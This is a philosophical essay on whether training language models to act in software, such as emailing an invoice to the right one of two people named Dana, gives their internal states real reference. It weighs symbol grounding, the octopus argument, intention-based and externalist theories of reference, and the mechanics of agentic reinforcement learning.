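# Does training language models to act in software ground their concepts in the things they refer to?

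## Reference, grounding and how a model is trained to act in software

Agentic training is a stage in making a language model in which the model acts on software, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a file system, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights based on the outcome of the task. Companies use it to turn systems that write text into systems that do office work. It also raises an old question in the philosophy of mind. Words like "file" and "Dana" refer to things, and a person who uses them can usually find the file or telephone Dana. After its first round of training, a language model has processed a very large amount of text but has had no contact with the things the text describes. Suppose the model then opens thousands of files and sends thousands of messages, and training adjusts its weights according to whether it picked the right ones. Does it now have internal states that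 are about files, messages and people, or has it only become better at handling text?

Some argue that acting doesn't supply the missing connection between a model's words and things in the world, because the results of an action reach the model as more text, or as pictures, to which the same argument applies. Others hold that the connection was never missing, because a model's words refer by inheritance from earlier speakers, as most people's words for distant things do. A third group thinks that rewarding a model's actions gives its internal states the function of tracking things in the world, and that having such a function is most of what reference requires. Direct evidence is scarce. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (October 2026) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether acting in an environment changes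 a model's representations of concepts.

### An invoice and two Danas

Suppose a user types "email the March invoice to Dana" to an agent (a language model plus the software that lets it act). The invoice is a PDF on the user's disk. The address book lists two people called Dana: Dana Okafor, a client who owes money for March work, and Dana Lindqvist, the user's accountant, who might also need an invoice. The user means the client. When the agent sends a message, the mail program puts a copy in the Sent folder. Delivery can still fail, for example because the address no longer works or a server refuses the attachment, so the Sent folder may hold a message that Okafor never received.

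The referent of a word or an internal state is the thing it is about. The user's phrase "the March invoice" refers to a particular document, and "Dana" refers to a particular person. A referent is different from a meaning, a point the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes from Frege. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2003) notes that "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" had the same referent at the time but different meanings. Similarly, "Dana" and "the client who hasn't paid" both refer to Okafor, but the agent could have the name in its address book without any record that the description fits.

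Referring to the wrong thing is also different from referring to nothing. If the agent writes to the accountant instead of the intended recipient, one natural description is that some state inside it stood for the intended recipient but got the recipient wrong. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. A photocopier that reproduces the name "Dana" does not misrepresent Dana, because nothing in it is about Dana. Part of the dispute is whether the agent misrepresents the recipient or, like the photocopier, represents no one.

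### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990) had posed the problem in an earlier paper of the same name, and illustrated it with two people who know no Chinese. The first is the philosopher John Searle, who, in Harnad's retelling, imagines doing by hand everything a computer would do to hold a written conversation in Chinese. He receives strings of characters, manipulates them only by shape, and returns strings that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. The characters have meaning only for the people he is corresponding with, as the words in a book have meaning for its readers.

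Harnad's example is a learner whose only source is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one unknown string and finds more unknown strings, without end. The task is hard but perhaps possible for somebody who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using a first language and their knowledge of the world. But Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. The example illustrates the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can be about things in the world without an outside interpreter supplying the meaning.

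Harnad posed the problem for programs that manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and hoped they would be part of the solution, since a network might learn to recognize horses from sensory input and so connect the word "horse" to the animal. A language model is a neural network, but in its basic form it receives only text, so it cannot learn to recognize horses in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore restate the problem for systems that compute over vectors. A model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts, such as "invoice" and "receipt", have vectors that are close together.

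These vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols of an old-fashioned program, because the statistics of language have shaped them. That doesn't obviously help. Being near "receipt" is a relation to another vector, and the model seems to be going round on what Coelho Mollo and Millière call a "carousel of numbers", with no more access to an actual invoice than the learner with the dictionary has. (The octopus in a much-discussed thought experiment, which learns to imitate telegraph messages without seeing anything they describe, is in the same position.)

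### Five things that people call grounding

Part of the trouble in this debate is the word itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of it, which the invoice can illustrate:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "Dana" to Dana Okafor.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as "invoice" to a stored visual impression of one.
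- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "invoice" to "payment" and "overdue".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, as when the agent replies "Which Dana?"
- Epistemic grounding connects an expression to information in a knowledge base, such as "Dana" to a row in the address book.

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers the original problem. A visual impression of an invoice is itself a representation, so tying the word to the impression doesn't explain how the impression comes to be about invoices. The row in the address book is also a representation, so the same question applies to it. Asking "Which Dana?" helps only if both parties' representations already refer to the Danas. Relational grounding has a further weakness, because many different networks of words could be internally coherent,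 and something other than coherence has to determine which of them fits the actual world. Some philosophers hold that a word's relations to other words are enough to give it meaning, at least for words like "and" and perhaps for many more. But an agent that has to reach one Dana and not the other needs its states to connect with a person, whatever else gives them meaning.

Searle's argument was about understanding, which is a larger question than grounding. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) records that he denied understanding to the man in the room, to the room as a whole, and to the room with cameras and microphones attached, since these would supply "just more Chinese". Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside, partly because Searle never explained what he meant by it. Their claim concerns only whether internal states can be about things. They think grounded states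 may be an important step towards understanding but doubt that they are enough for it. That seems right for the agent in the example, which could have a state about one particular PDF without any grasp of why people pay invoices.

Consciousness is even further removed from reference. Harnad uses "grounded" for the capacity to pick out what one's symbols refer to, and treats consciousness as a separate property that may or may not accompany it. On his account, a robot could live among people undetected for a lifetime and still feel nothing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) similarly point out that a system may have some limited form of agency, but that this would not imply that it is conscious. So showing that the agent's states refer to Dana Okafor would not settle whether the agent understands or feels anything, and proving that it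 feels nothing would not show that its states fail to refer.

### How the training works

A model on its own only produces tokens. The harness is the program around it that builds its prompts, shows it what is on the screen and carries out its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The environment is the software that the harness operates, which may be live or a copy.

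The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team at a Shanghai company trained three models to use desktop programs and websites. Before a model can do anything, somebody has to construct a task. In NorthCUA, a task specification contains the request, the input files, the software configuration and the requirements for judging the result. In one of the team's illustrative tasks, the agent gets a workbook and a spreadsheet program and has to export a PDF that highlights the overdue invoices. For the task with the two Danas, the builders would need a mail program, an address book and a folder of invoices, very likely in a sandbox, which is a closed copy or imitation of real software.

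The harness then sets up the environment and gives the model the instruction and a first observation, usually a screenshot, a text version of what is on the page, or both. The model outputs an action, such as a click on the address book, and the harness performs it. The software is now in a different state, so the harness gives the model a new observation. NorthCUA attaches a new screenshot or page view to the result of any action that changes something. These steps repeat many times while the agent looks up the name, chooses one of two entries, attaches a file and presses Send.

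When the attempt ends, a program written for that task or a judge, which is often another model, checks whether the task succeeded. In the workbook task, this check covers the saved PDF and its highlighting. In Dana's case, it might involve searching the Sent folder for a message to Okafor's address with the right attachment. The result determines the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

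Last comes the change to the weights. NorthCUA uses a method called group-relative policy optimisation, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. In the method's standard form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Say that two of eight attempts reach the right Dana. The average is 0.25, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to the scores. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the comparison teaches nothing. The NorthCUA team accordingly starts this stage with tasks on which trial attempts had come out differently.

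Reinforcement learning of this kind is the last of three training stages in NorthCUA. In the first stage, the model learns from recorded examples, including more than four million steps from desktop and web attempts. In the second, it learns from a smaller set of long workflows whose outcomes had passed a check. The model imitates successful actions in both of these stages and is penalized for failures in its own new attempts only in the last.

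The standard notation for this comes from reinforcement learning. It is useful because several arguments about grounding depend on which of these items affect the reward.

| Symbol | Name | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | state | the full condition of the mail program, address book and disk at step $t$ |
| $o_t$ | observation | the screenshot or text that the harness passes to the model |
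| $a_t$ | action | a click, some typing, a command |
| $T$ | transition | how the software responds: $T(s_t, a_t)$ gives $s_{t+1}$, sometimes with an element of chance |
| $R$ | reward | the number that follows from the checker's verdict |
| $\pi_\theta$ | policy | the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action |

Van Duijn and colleagues write the policy as a function of the state. For software agents, it is safer to separate the observation from the state, because the model never receives $s_t$ directly and two different states can produce the same observation. For example, a Sent folder looks the same an hour later whether the message was delivered or lost.

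Compare this with how a language model starts out. In pretraining, as Millière and Buckner set it out, the model estimates

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

over an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. If a page reads "I emailed the March invoice to", the model spreads its probability over possible continuations and the algorithm nudges it towards whatever the page has. There is no $T$ here. The guess alters nothing, and the next page is the same whatever the model guessed. The standard of success is also just another token. In agentic training the algorithm typically adjusts the probabilities of only those tokens that the model produced as part of its attempt. The observations influence what the model does, but it earns no credit for predicting them.

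Training on human ratings lies somewhere in between. In the procedure that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, developers pick prompts that tend to draw out bad answers and have the model answer each one several times. People rank the answers by norms such as helpfulness and truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model against those predictions. This training uses a reward, but the rater judges only text. "I've sent the invoice to Dana" could rank highly in a conversation with no invoice or mail program. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that ratings for truthfulness can be enough to ground a model, since on the theory they favour, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about it and a history of learning has given it the function of doing so. In agentic training, the reward can depend on $s$,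 or at least on whatever part of $s$ the checker inspects.

### How an output reaches an object

The model still produces only strings of tokens, and the harness has to turn them into events in software such as a mail program. To refer to a file, the model produces a path such as `/home/user/invoices/2026-03.pdf`. The harness passes the path to the operating system, which follows the folder names to one file. If somebody has since saved another document under that name, the same path leads to the new document.

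When a harness presents a web page as text, by contrast, it attaches an identifier to each element, and the model names that identifier in its action (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*). In WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, an action can be "click [1582]", and the harness then clicks the element it numbered 1582. That number doesn't resemble a Send button, just as the numeral 2, in Harnad's example from arithmetic, doesn't resemble a pair of things, and it may not belong to the same button on another page.

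If the model works from a screenshot, it gives a position instead, for example 1140 pixels across and 86 down, and the click lands on whatever is at that point at that moment. If a notification slides over the Send button first, the click opens the notification. NorthCUA's desktop software tracks which window is in front and where keyboard input will go, so that an action reaches the intended control. The team also trains its models separately on positioning, using screenshots, descriptions of a control and the correct coordinates, and calls this skill "grounding", which is a sixth use of the word. Like referential grounding, it matches a phrase to one particular item, but the match is to a place in a picture, which again raises the question of what the picture is about.

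When a model outputs "click [1582]" and presses a real button, the output refers to the button only through a link made by whoever wrote the harness. A random number generator wired to the same harness would press the same button if it produced 1582. AI programs have long had such links. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968, could move simulated blocks in response to typed English because hand-written code fixed which words went with which features of the simulated world. Nobody took that to have solved the grounding problem Harnad later described.

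The model's activations, not the harness, determine the choice of 1582 over 1583, and training has been reshaping those activations. If some state in the model refers to the Send button, the reason must lie in how that state responds to different pages and in why training left the model with a state that responds that way.

### Referents inside the software and beyond it

The invoice example contains two sorts of referent, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. The PDF, the message and the Send button are parts of the environment and belong to $s$. The agent can act on them directly and will often see the change in its next observation, and a checker can inspect them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case of this sort, in which an agent deletes a file and then can no longer open it. They write that the world has given such an agent feedback on its use of the words "file"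 and "delete", which supplies the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics asked for. They add that the feedback arrives mostly as text in the model's context window, and affects the weights only if developers use the record of the attempt for further training.

Dana Okafor is not part of $s$. The address book has a row with a name and an address. Messages sent to that address go to a mail server and then to a mailbox, where Okafor may read them. The agent's only contact with Okafor is whatever comes back along the same route. The debt is even harder to reach because it has no location. It exists because two people made an agreement and one of them hasn't paid. Deleting the PDF does not cancel it, and however often the agent attaches the file correctly, nothing in the environment need change when Okafor pays. "Invoice" can mean either the file, which is in $s$, or the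 bill Okafor has to pay, which is not, so the disk may hold three copies of the PDF when there is only one bill.

In a sandbox, the address book row, the Sent folder and the button exist, but the builders made up both Danas and nobody owes anyone anything. A model could train on invoices there for months and learn to tell one row from another reliably. If the builders never simulated a failed delivery, none of the model's weights would depend on whether a message had reached anybody.

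## The view that acting in software adds only more text

Doubts about agents mostly start from an older argument about models that only read. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, divide language into form and meaning. Form is whatever anyone can observe of it, such as marks on a page, movements of the mouth or the bytes of a text file. Meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

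that pairs each expression $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ it can convey. An intent is about something outside language, and a hearer understands an expression by working back from $e$ to $i$. When the user types "email the March invoice to Dana", the string is $e$, and $i$ is the request that Okafor, the client, should get a particular PDF. A learner that receives only strings sees one column of a two-column table. Bender and Koller hold that no quantity of entries in that column is enough to fill in the other.

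They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. It has never seen a stick, and it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

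The bear example was partly a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would easily give sensible advice. Their argument about the training signal still holds, and it is clearest in their programming example. A model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no compiler and no record of what any program did when it ran, and is then asked to run a program. The text of the code doesn't include what happens on execution, so the model has had no way to learn it. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which record the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to recognize and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding".

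That is a large concession for agents, because an agent in training can run code thousands of times and see the results. Bender and Koller also list computer file systems among the things that intents can be about, so a file is outside language in their sense. They allow, too, that a system could learn meaning from richer data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. If the checker rewards only messages that go to Okafor's address, the reward carries some information about which Dana the user meant. It seems hard to call this signal pure form, so extending the octopus argument to agents requires a further step.

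### A second cable

We can extend the thought experiment by giving the octopus another cable, which runs to a machine with an arm on A's island. The octopus sends "lift coconut" and gets back "lifted" or "arm jammed", and over time it learns which strings bring which replies. A sceptic will say that the octopus now has two streams of text to correlate instead of one, but has still never encountered a coconut.

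Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take this line on agents that search the web or run code. They represent a model's route from a question to a claim about the world as a chain of relations between sets:

$$H \to C' \to G \times C' \to O \to \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

A person writes a prompt, a trained model processes it and produces an output, and a human reader interprets that output as claims about the world. People also experience the world directly, but the model does not. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text by people who had already connected their words to things. A tool's output enters the same process as more content, and repeating that process does not ground it.

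The diagram assumes some of what it is supposed to establish. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a single question and a single answer, so it has no arrow for an output that changes the world. An output such as "Click [1582]" changes the mail program without a person reading it first. They also place tool outputs in a set that they define as text written by people. Some tool outputs, such as web pages, fit that definition. But if the agent tries to open a deleted invoice and gets "No such file", nobody wrote that message about the invoice. A programmer chose the words, and the state of the disk determines whether they appear.

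The octopus can also learn more from the second cable than from the first, where it can only listen. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses just by listening about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, though they don't decide whether it represents the catapult. On the second cable it can test a hypothesis. If it sends "lift coconut" twice and the second reply is "nothing there", it has learned something it couldn't have learned by listening to A and B. This still doesn't show that any state in the octopus is about coconuts, since a good enough theory of the strings might predict the same replies. But because the octopus can run such tests, "it's all text" isn't a complete objection, and sceptics have to say what is missing. They have named several things, only some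 of which agentic training could supply.

### Intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning because such meaning requires the right kind of intention, which the models can't plausibly have. They don't deny that the outputs are useful or that people learn from them. On their account, readers give the words a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as a walker might "read" a sentence in a trail left by chance by an ant in the sand.

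Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to support the first premise. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. The name "Dana" is ambiguous in a similar way when an agent reports "I've emailed Dana". If no intention picks out Dana Okafor or Dana Lindqvist, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say there is no fact about which Dana the report concerns.

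To have the intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, a speaker needs only internal representations that correspond to things and explain what the speaker says. The speaker doesn't need a concept of meaning or communication. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her concept of the animal produced the sentence. An agent would meet much of this standard if it had separate internal states for the two Danas and one of those states led it to choose Okafor's address.

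One of their reasons why a model could not have such states is that the word "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, and "Muhammad" gets a single vector although millions of people have the name. This is true only at the input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates a word's vector based on the words before it, so "bat" after "cricket" and "bat" after "cave" can soon have different vectors. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent's states distinguish two people named Dana.

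Another reason given for this view is that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any intention it had would be to predict the next one. That describes agentic training poorly. The algorithm does raise or lower the probability of tokens, but it does so based on the results of the model's actions, such as where a message went, and no existing text determines the right answer.

The best argument from proponents of this view uses an imagined language called English*. It has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but they mean something wildly different. A model trained on English* text would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so the weights can't be sensitive to what the sentences mean. This argument is hard to answer for a model that only reads.

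The thought experiment gives a different result for a model trained as an agent. Suppose that in English*, "delete" means what "copy" means in English. The text is unchanged, so pretraining produces the same weights as before. But users who ask the agent to "delete the invoice" want to end up with two invoices. A checker built to their wishes rewards attempts that leave two, so agentic training produces different weights. The original argument still holds for differences the checker can't detect. If "Dana" named a different person with the same email address, every reward would stay the same, and so would the weights. By this test, agentic training could make a model sensitive to the difference between deleting and copying, but not to which person "Dana" names.

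### Bodily and felt contact

Harnad worried instead that the learner with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary can't pick out the things the words refer to, and he doesn't require any feeling to accompany this capacity. An agent that works from screenshots and can find the Send button in mail programs with different layouts seems to have a small part of this capacity, for buttons. It could not pick out Dana Okafor in a room, though training with cameras or robots might narrow this gap. By Harnad's standard, then, whether an agent's words are grounded can differ from one word to the next.

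Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, sets a standard that training models to act in software could not meet. (The journal issue carries that date, but the article cites work from 2026.) On this account, organisms achieve grounding through encounters with things that matter to them. A cat tracking a mouse has it without language. A child first meets dogs, then absorbs the sound "dog" into those encounters, then learns to use the word in general statements such as "dogs are mammals", and can finally move between the two uses. Cojocariu calls the last stage reference proper and holds that nobody can go through the stages in another order. On this account, language models start at the third stage, using words in general statements, and stay there.

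Part of the case for this view is that a language model's states lack a current causal connection to the things they are associated with, and agents weaken that part. When a fly crosses a frog's field of vision, cells in the frog's eye fire, and they stop when the fly has gone. A text-trained state associated with fire has real fires in its causal history, but a fire burning nearby doesn't change it. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth, which keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air. If the model were connected to the base's pressure sensors, it would receive a reading that depends on conditions outside. Similarly, if somebody deletes the March invoice from a folder, an agent's next directory listing lacks it, and activations that depend on the listing change too. While the agent is working, its link to the folder is closer to the frog's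 link to the fly than to a text-trained state's link to past fires.

The other arguments for the view still stand, because they concern how the model learned. Agentic training comes last, after the model has acquired its whole vocabulary. It can pool several attempts at the same task into one update, whereas a child meets dogs one at a time, from one place and with something at stake. van Duijn and colleagues also note the absence of physical stakes, since nothing a model does can injure or kill it in any meaningful sense. Cojocariu adds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. Almost no experiment on a language model could therefore refute the view, but the view also implies the same conclusion about every such model, however it was trained and whatever it can do. The view depends on the claim that reference requires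 felt encounters. This is a philosophical claim about reference in general, and Harnad's definition does not depend on it.

Floridi and colleagues rely on a similar claim when they discuss experiments from 2023 in which Carta and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning in interactive environments. They grant that this improved the fit between language and action in limited domains, but argue that such a system's "experience" consists of processing digital representations. They extend the point to robots with cameras. However, people's brains also receive the world as signals. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asked how the electrical potentials and chemical compounds inside human skulls come to mean anything. If converting the world into signals prevented grounding, human nerves would prevent it too. Floridi and colleagues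 can answer that people experience what the signals carry, but then their argument depends on feeling again, and the digital format is no longer part of it.

It is also unclear what bodily contact would add for files, since people can't touch a PDF either. The accountant Lindqvist knows one as an icon that opens when clicked, which is roughly what the agent gets from a screenshot. The objection is much stronger for "coconut", because people can touch and taste coconuts.

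### A place among speakers who answer for what they say

Floridi and colleagues raise an objection that doesn't depend on whether the agent has a body. Following the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, they hold that having a concept means taking part in giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that snow is white commits to that claim, and others may ask for a justification and hold the speaker responsible if there isn't one. On this view, a reward signal resembles this exchange only superficially. When the agent sends an invoice to the wrong Dana and gets a low score, the algorithm changes its weights, but the agent doesn't take the score as a reason and cannot dispute it. The people who built or used the system are the ones held responsible for the mistake.

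Agentic training provides plenty of correction. Developers could also reward an agent for explaining why it chose Dana, or for admitting a mistake when a user points one out. Floridi and colleagues would not count any of this, because they think real participation requires experience and intentionality as well as accountability. Accountability is also partly a status that other people grant, and changing the weights cannot grant it. A legislature might grant it by deciding that an agent can owe damages, but it would be strange if the law gave the agent's states a referent that they had lacked the day before.

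Lawyers sometimes treat reference as a condition for being accountable as a speaker, rather than the reverse. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, holds that an agent can't testify in court or enter into a contract unless its symbols are connected to the world it shares with other people. If reference also required accountability, nobody could acquire either. Children evidently acquire both, and a toddler who points and says "dog" seems to be talking about the dog long before anyone holds the toddler accountable for much. This suggests that accountability matters more for making a claim than for picking something out. An agent that reports "I've emailed Dana" may not have vouched for anything, but it could still have a state that picks out Dana Okafor's row in the address book.

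### Does the harness do the referring?

One could also accept that something in the system reaches the Send button but deny that it is the model. Whoever wrote the harness linked "1582" to the button, and the octopus with two cables likewise depends on whoever built the machine at the far end. Perhaps all the reference is in the translation, and the model only handles numbers.

The harness does the routing, much as a telephone exchange connects a number to a particular phone. The exchange doesn't stop the caller from referring to the person who answers, so the harness's role doesn't show that the model fails to refer. But the caller could think about that person before dialling, and whether the agent has that ability is what is in dispute, so the comparison doesn't show that the model succeeds either.

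Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree with the sceptics. In their 2026 post they write that a language model attached to a robot gains no new ability to refer merely because another part of the system moves around. They then ask what bears content in an agent: the base model, the temporary state of everything around it, a planning module, or a tool-using loop that extends over time. They suggest that different components might get their content in different ways, but leave the question open.

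Whether training matters depends on whether the model, the harness, or the loop connecting them does the referring. If the harness does, programmers fixed the referents when they wrote the code, and rewarding the model doesn't change them. The loop is a more attractive candidate. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the logs and stored facts in a harness to the notebook in a well-known argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner reliably consults it. An agent might then refer to Okafor through the address book, even if nothing in its weights is about Okafor. But that loop exists as soon as someone connects the model to a mail program, before any agentic training. Such training changes only the weights, so it could help create reference only in the model itself.

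One way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's is to change the harness. If a model learned with numbered page elements, researchers could renumber them or have the model give positions on a screenshot instead. If it still finds the Send button, it isn't relying on the original numbering. If it fails, it may have learned little more than the code one harness uses for page elements. Success wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, but it would be harder to attribute everything to the harness.

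### A person at a terminal

The "only text" argument, taken at face value, also applies to some people. A bookkeeper who works from home for a company in another country may never have met Dana Okafor, spoken to anyone who has, or held one of the company's invoices. The bookkeeper learns about Okafor only from text on a screen and responds only by typing. If a string from a tool can never connect its recipient to anything but other strings, the bookkeeper can't refer to Okafor, which hardly anybody would accept. Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that cats cause text about cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to a reader's states, even if it is long. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure produces both.

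Sceptics reply that the bookkeeper had experience of the world before coming to the terminal. Bender and Koller stress that infants learn language by attending to things together with other people, and cite a finding that English-learning babies picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television. Cojocariu would say that the bookkeeper has met people and paid bills, and that the word "client" coordinates with those encounters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that the bookkeeper has separate concepts of the two Danas. Harnad's distinction applies here too, since a person can learn a second language from a dictionary but not a first.

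This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to accept that text and typed commands can direct a thought to one particular person, provided the thinker already has whatever else is needed. Nothing in the bookkeeper's earlier life involves Okafor, so whatever directs the bookkeeper's thoughts to Okafor rather than to some other client must have come through the terminal. The sceptics' remaining disagreement is over what else the thinker needs. Agentic training might produce it if it is a set of internal states that keep the two Danas apart and guide what the agent does, but not if it is a childhood.

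## The view that models' words refer before any training in action

The bookkeeper can think about Dana Okafor without ever having met anyone who knows her. Externalist philosophers explain this by arguing that what a word refers to depends largely on how the word reached the speaker, whether or not the speaker knows that history. If they are right, the words of a model trained on text that people wrote may refer before agentic training, in which case that training isn't the source of their reference.

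### Kripke's chains and Putnam's experts

An older theory holds that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke argued that this can't be right, because people who have only false information about someone can still refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved that, so Luke's description fits Gödel. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. On Kripke's account, somebody names a person, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Luke's word refers to Peano because it reached him through a chain of speakers that began with Peano.

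Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "beech", they have made a mistake, so the word must refer to beeches even when they use it. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of a community can tell the trees apart and everyone else defers to them. He also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. "Invoice" probably works in a similar way. Most people would struggle to say how an invoice differs from a statement of account, and they leave the matter to accountants and tax offices.

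### From speakers to language models

Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the argument that a model receives only form. They argue that the strings in the training data have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has any access to those histories. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and would guess wrongly about whom it connects the name to. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would have no such history. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read seems closer to Luke than to the ants.

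Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they offer a thought experiment in favour. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with anyone is through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well. They expect most people to accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. Izzy is a harder case for sceptics than the bookkeeper, because he has no earlier life among people and objects to draw on. But he has a human brain, and presumably feelings, so someone who thinks reference requires these could accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a model's do.

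Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this leaves out Kripke's own condition that a person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen had considered this condition. They suggest that an implicit intention, of the kind a small child has, might be enough, but leave open whether a model can have one.

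Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that a model doesn't need the intention, whose purpose is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People form the intention when they learn a name. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and they keep referring to the same person unless they decide to use it differently. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so a model cannot decide to change how it uses a name. Its developers designed it to use words as the training texts use them, and this design serves the same purpose as the intention. Koch extends the argument from names to terms for kinds of things, which would presumably include "invoice". Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), calls the strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it.

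Koch's argument works best for a name like "Peano", where nearly every use in the training data leads back to one man. Many people are named "Dana", and a design that preserves the general pattern of the name's use doesn't determine which of them a particular "Dana" refers to.

### Reference at second hand

Some philosophers accept that models' words refer, but only derivatively. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join Kripke's chains. Training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which, much as somebody might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. What Kant meant by a sentence doesn't affect the count. Wheeler thinks the outputs can still be true or false, because designers built the system to give true answers. A thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth for the same reason, although it has no intentions.

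Wheeler gives an example similar to the case of the two Danas. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and their bank sends automated messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler meant himself when he wrote "Samuel" on the bank's form, and the bank's computer uses the name he entered. The standing intentions of the bank and its customers determine whom the name refers to. By the same reasoning, if the user's mail program sent Okafor an automatic reminder that began "Dear Dana", the name would refer to Okafor with no language model involved.

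Koch and Wheeler disagree about how a model's words come to refer, but neither gives agentic training a role. Koch traces their reference to the text that people wrote, and Wheeler to the designers' purposes. People who build an agent to email the right client have purposes that the builders of a pure text predictor lacked, but they have those purposes before agentic training begins.

Wheeler's account also leaves Harnad's problem unsolved, because it relies on designers, who are outside the system. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, argues only that the words a model produces refer, and sets aside whether the model itself refers to anything. On their accounts, a word can refer to Okafor even if nothing inside the model does.

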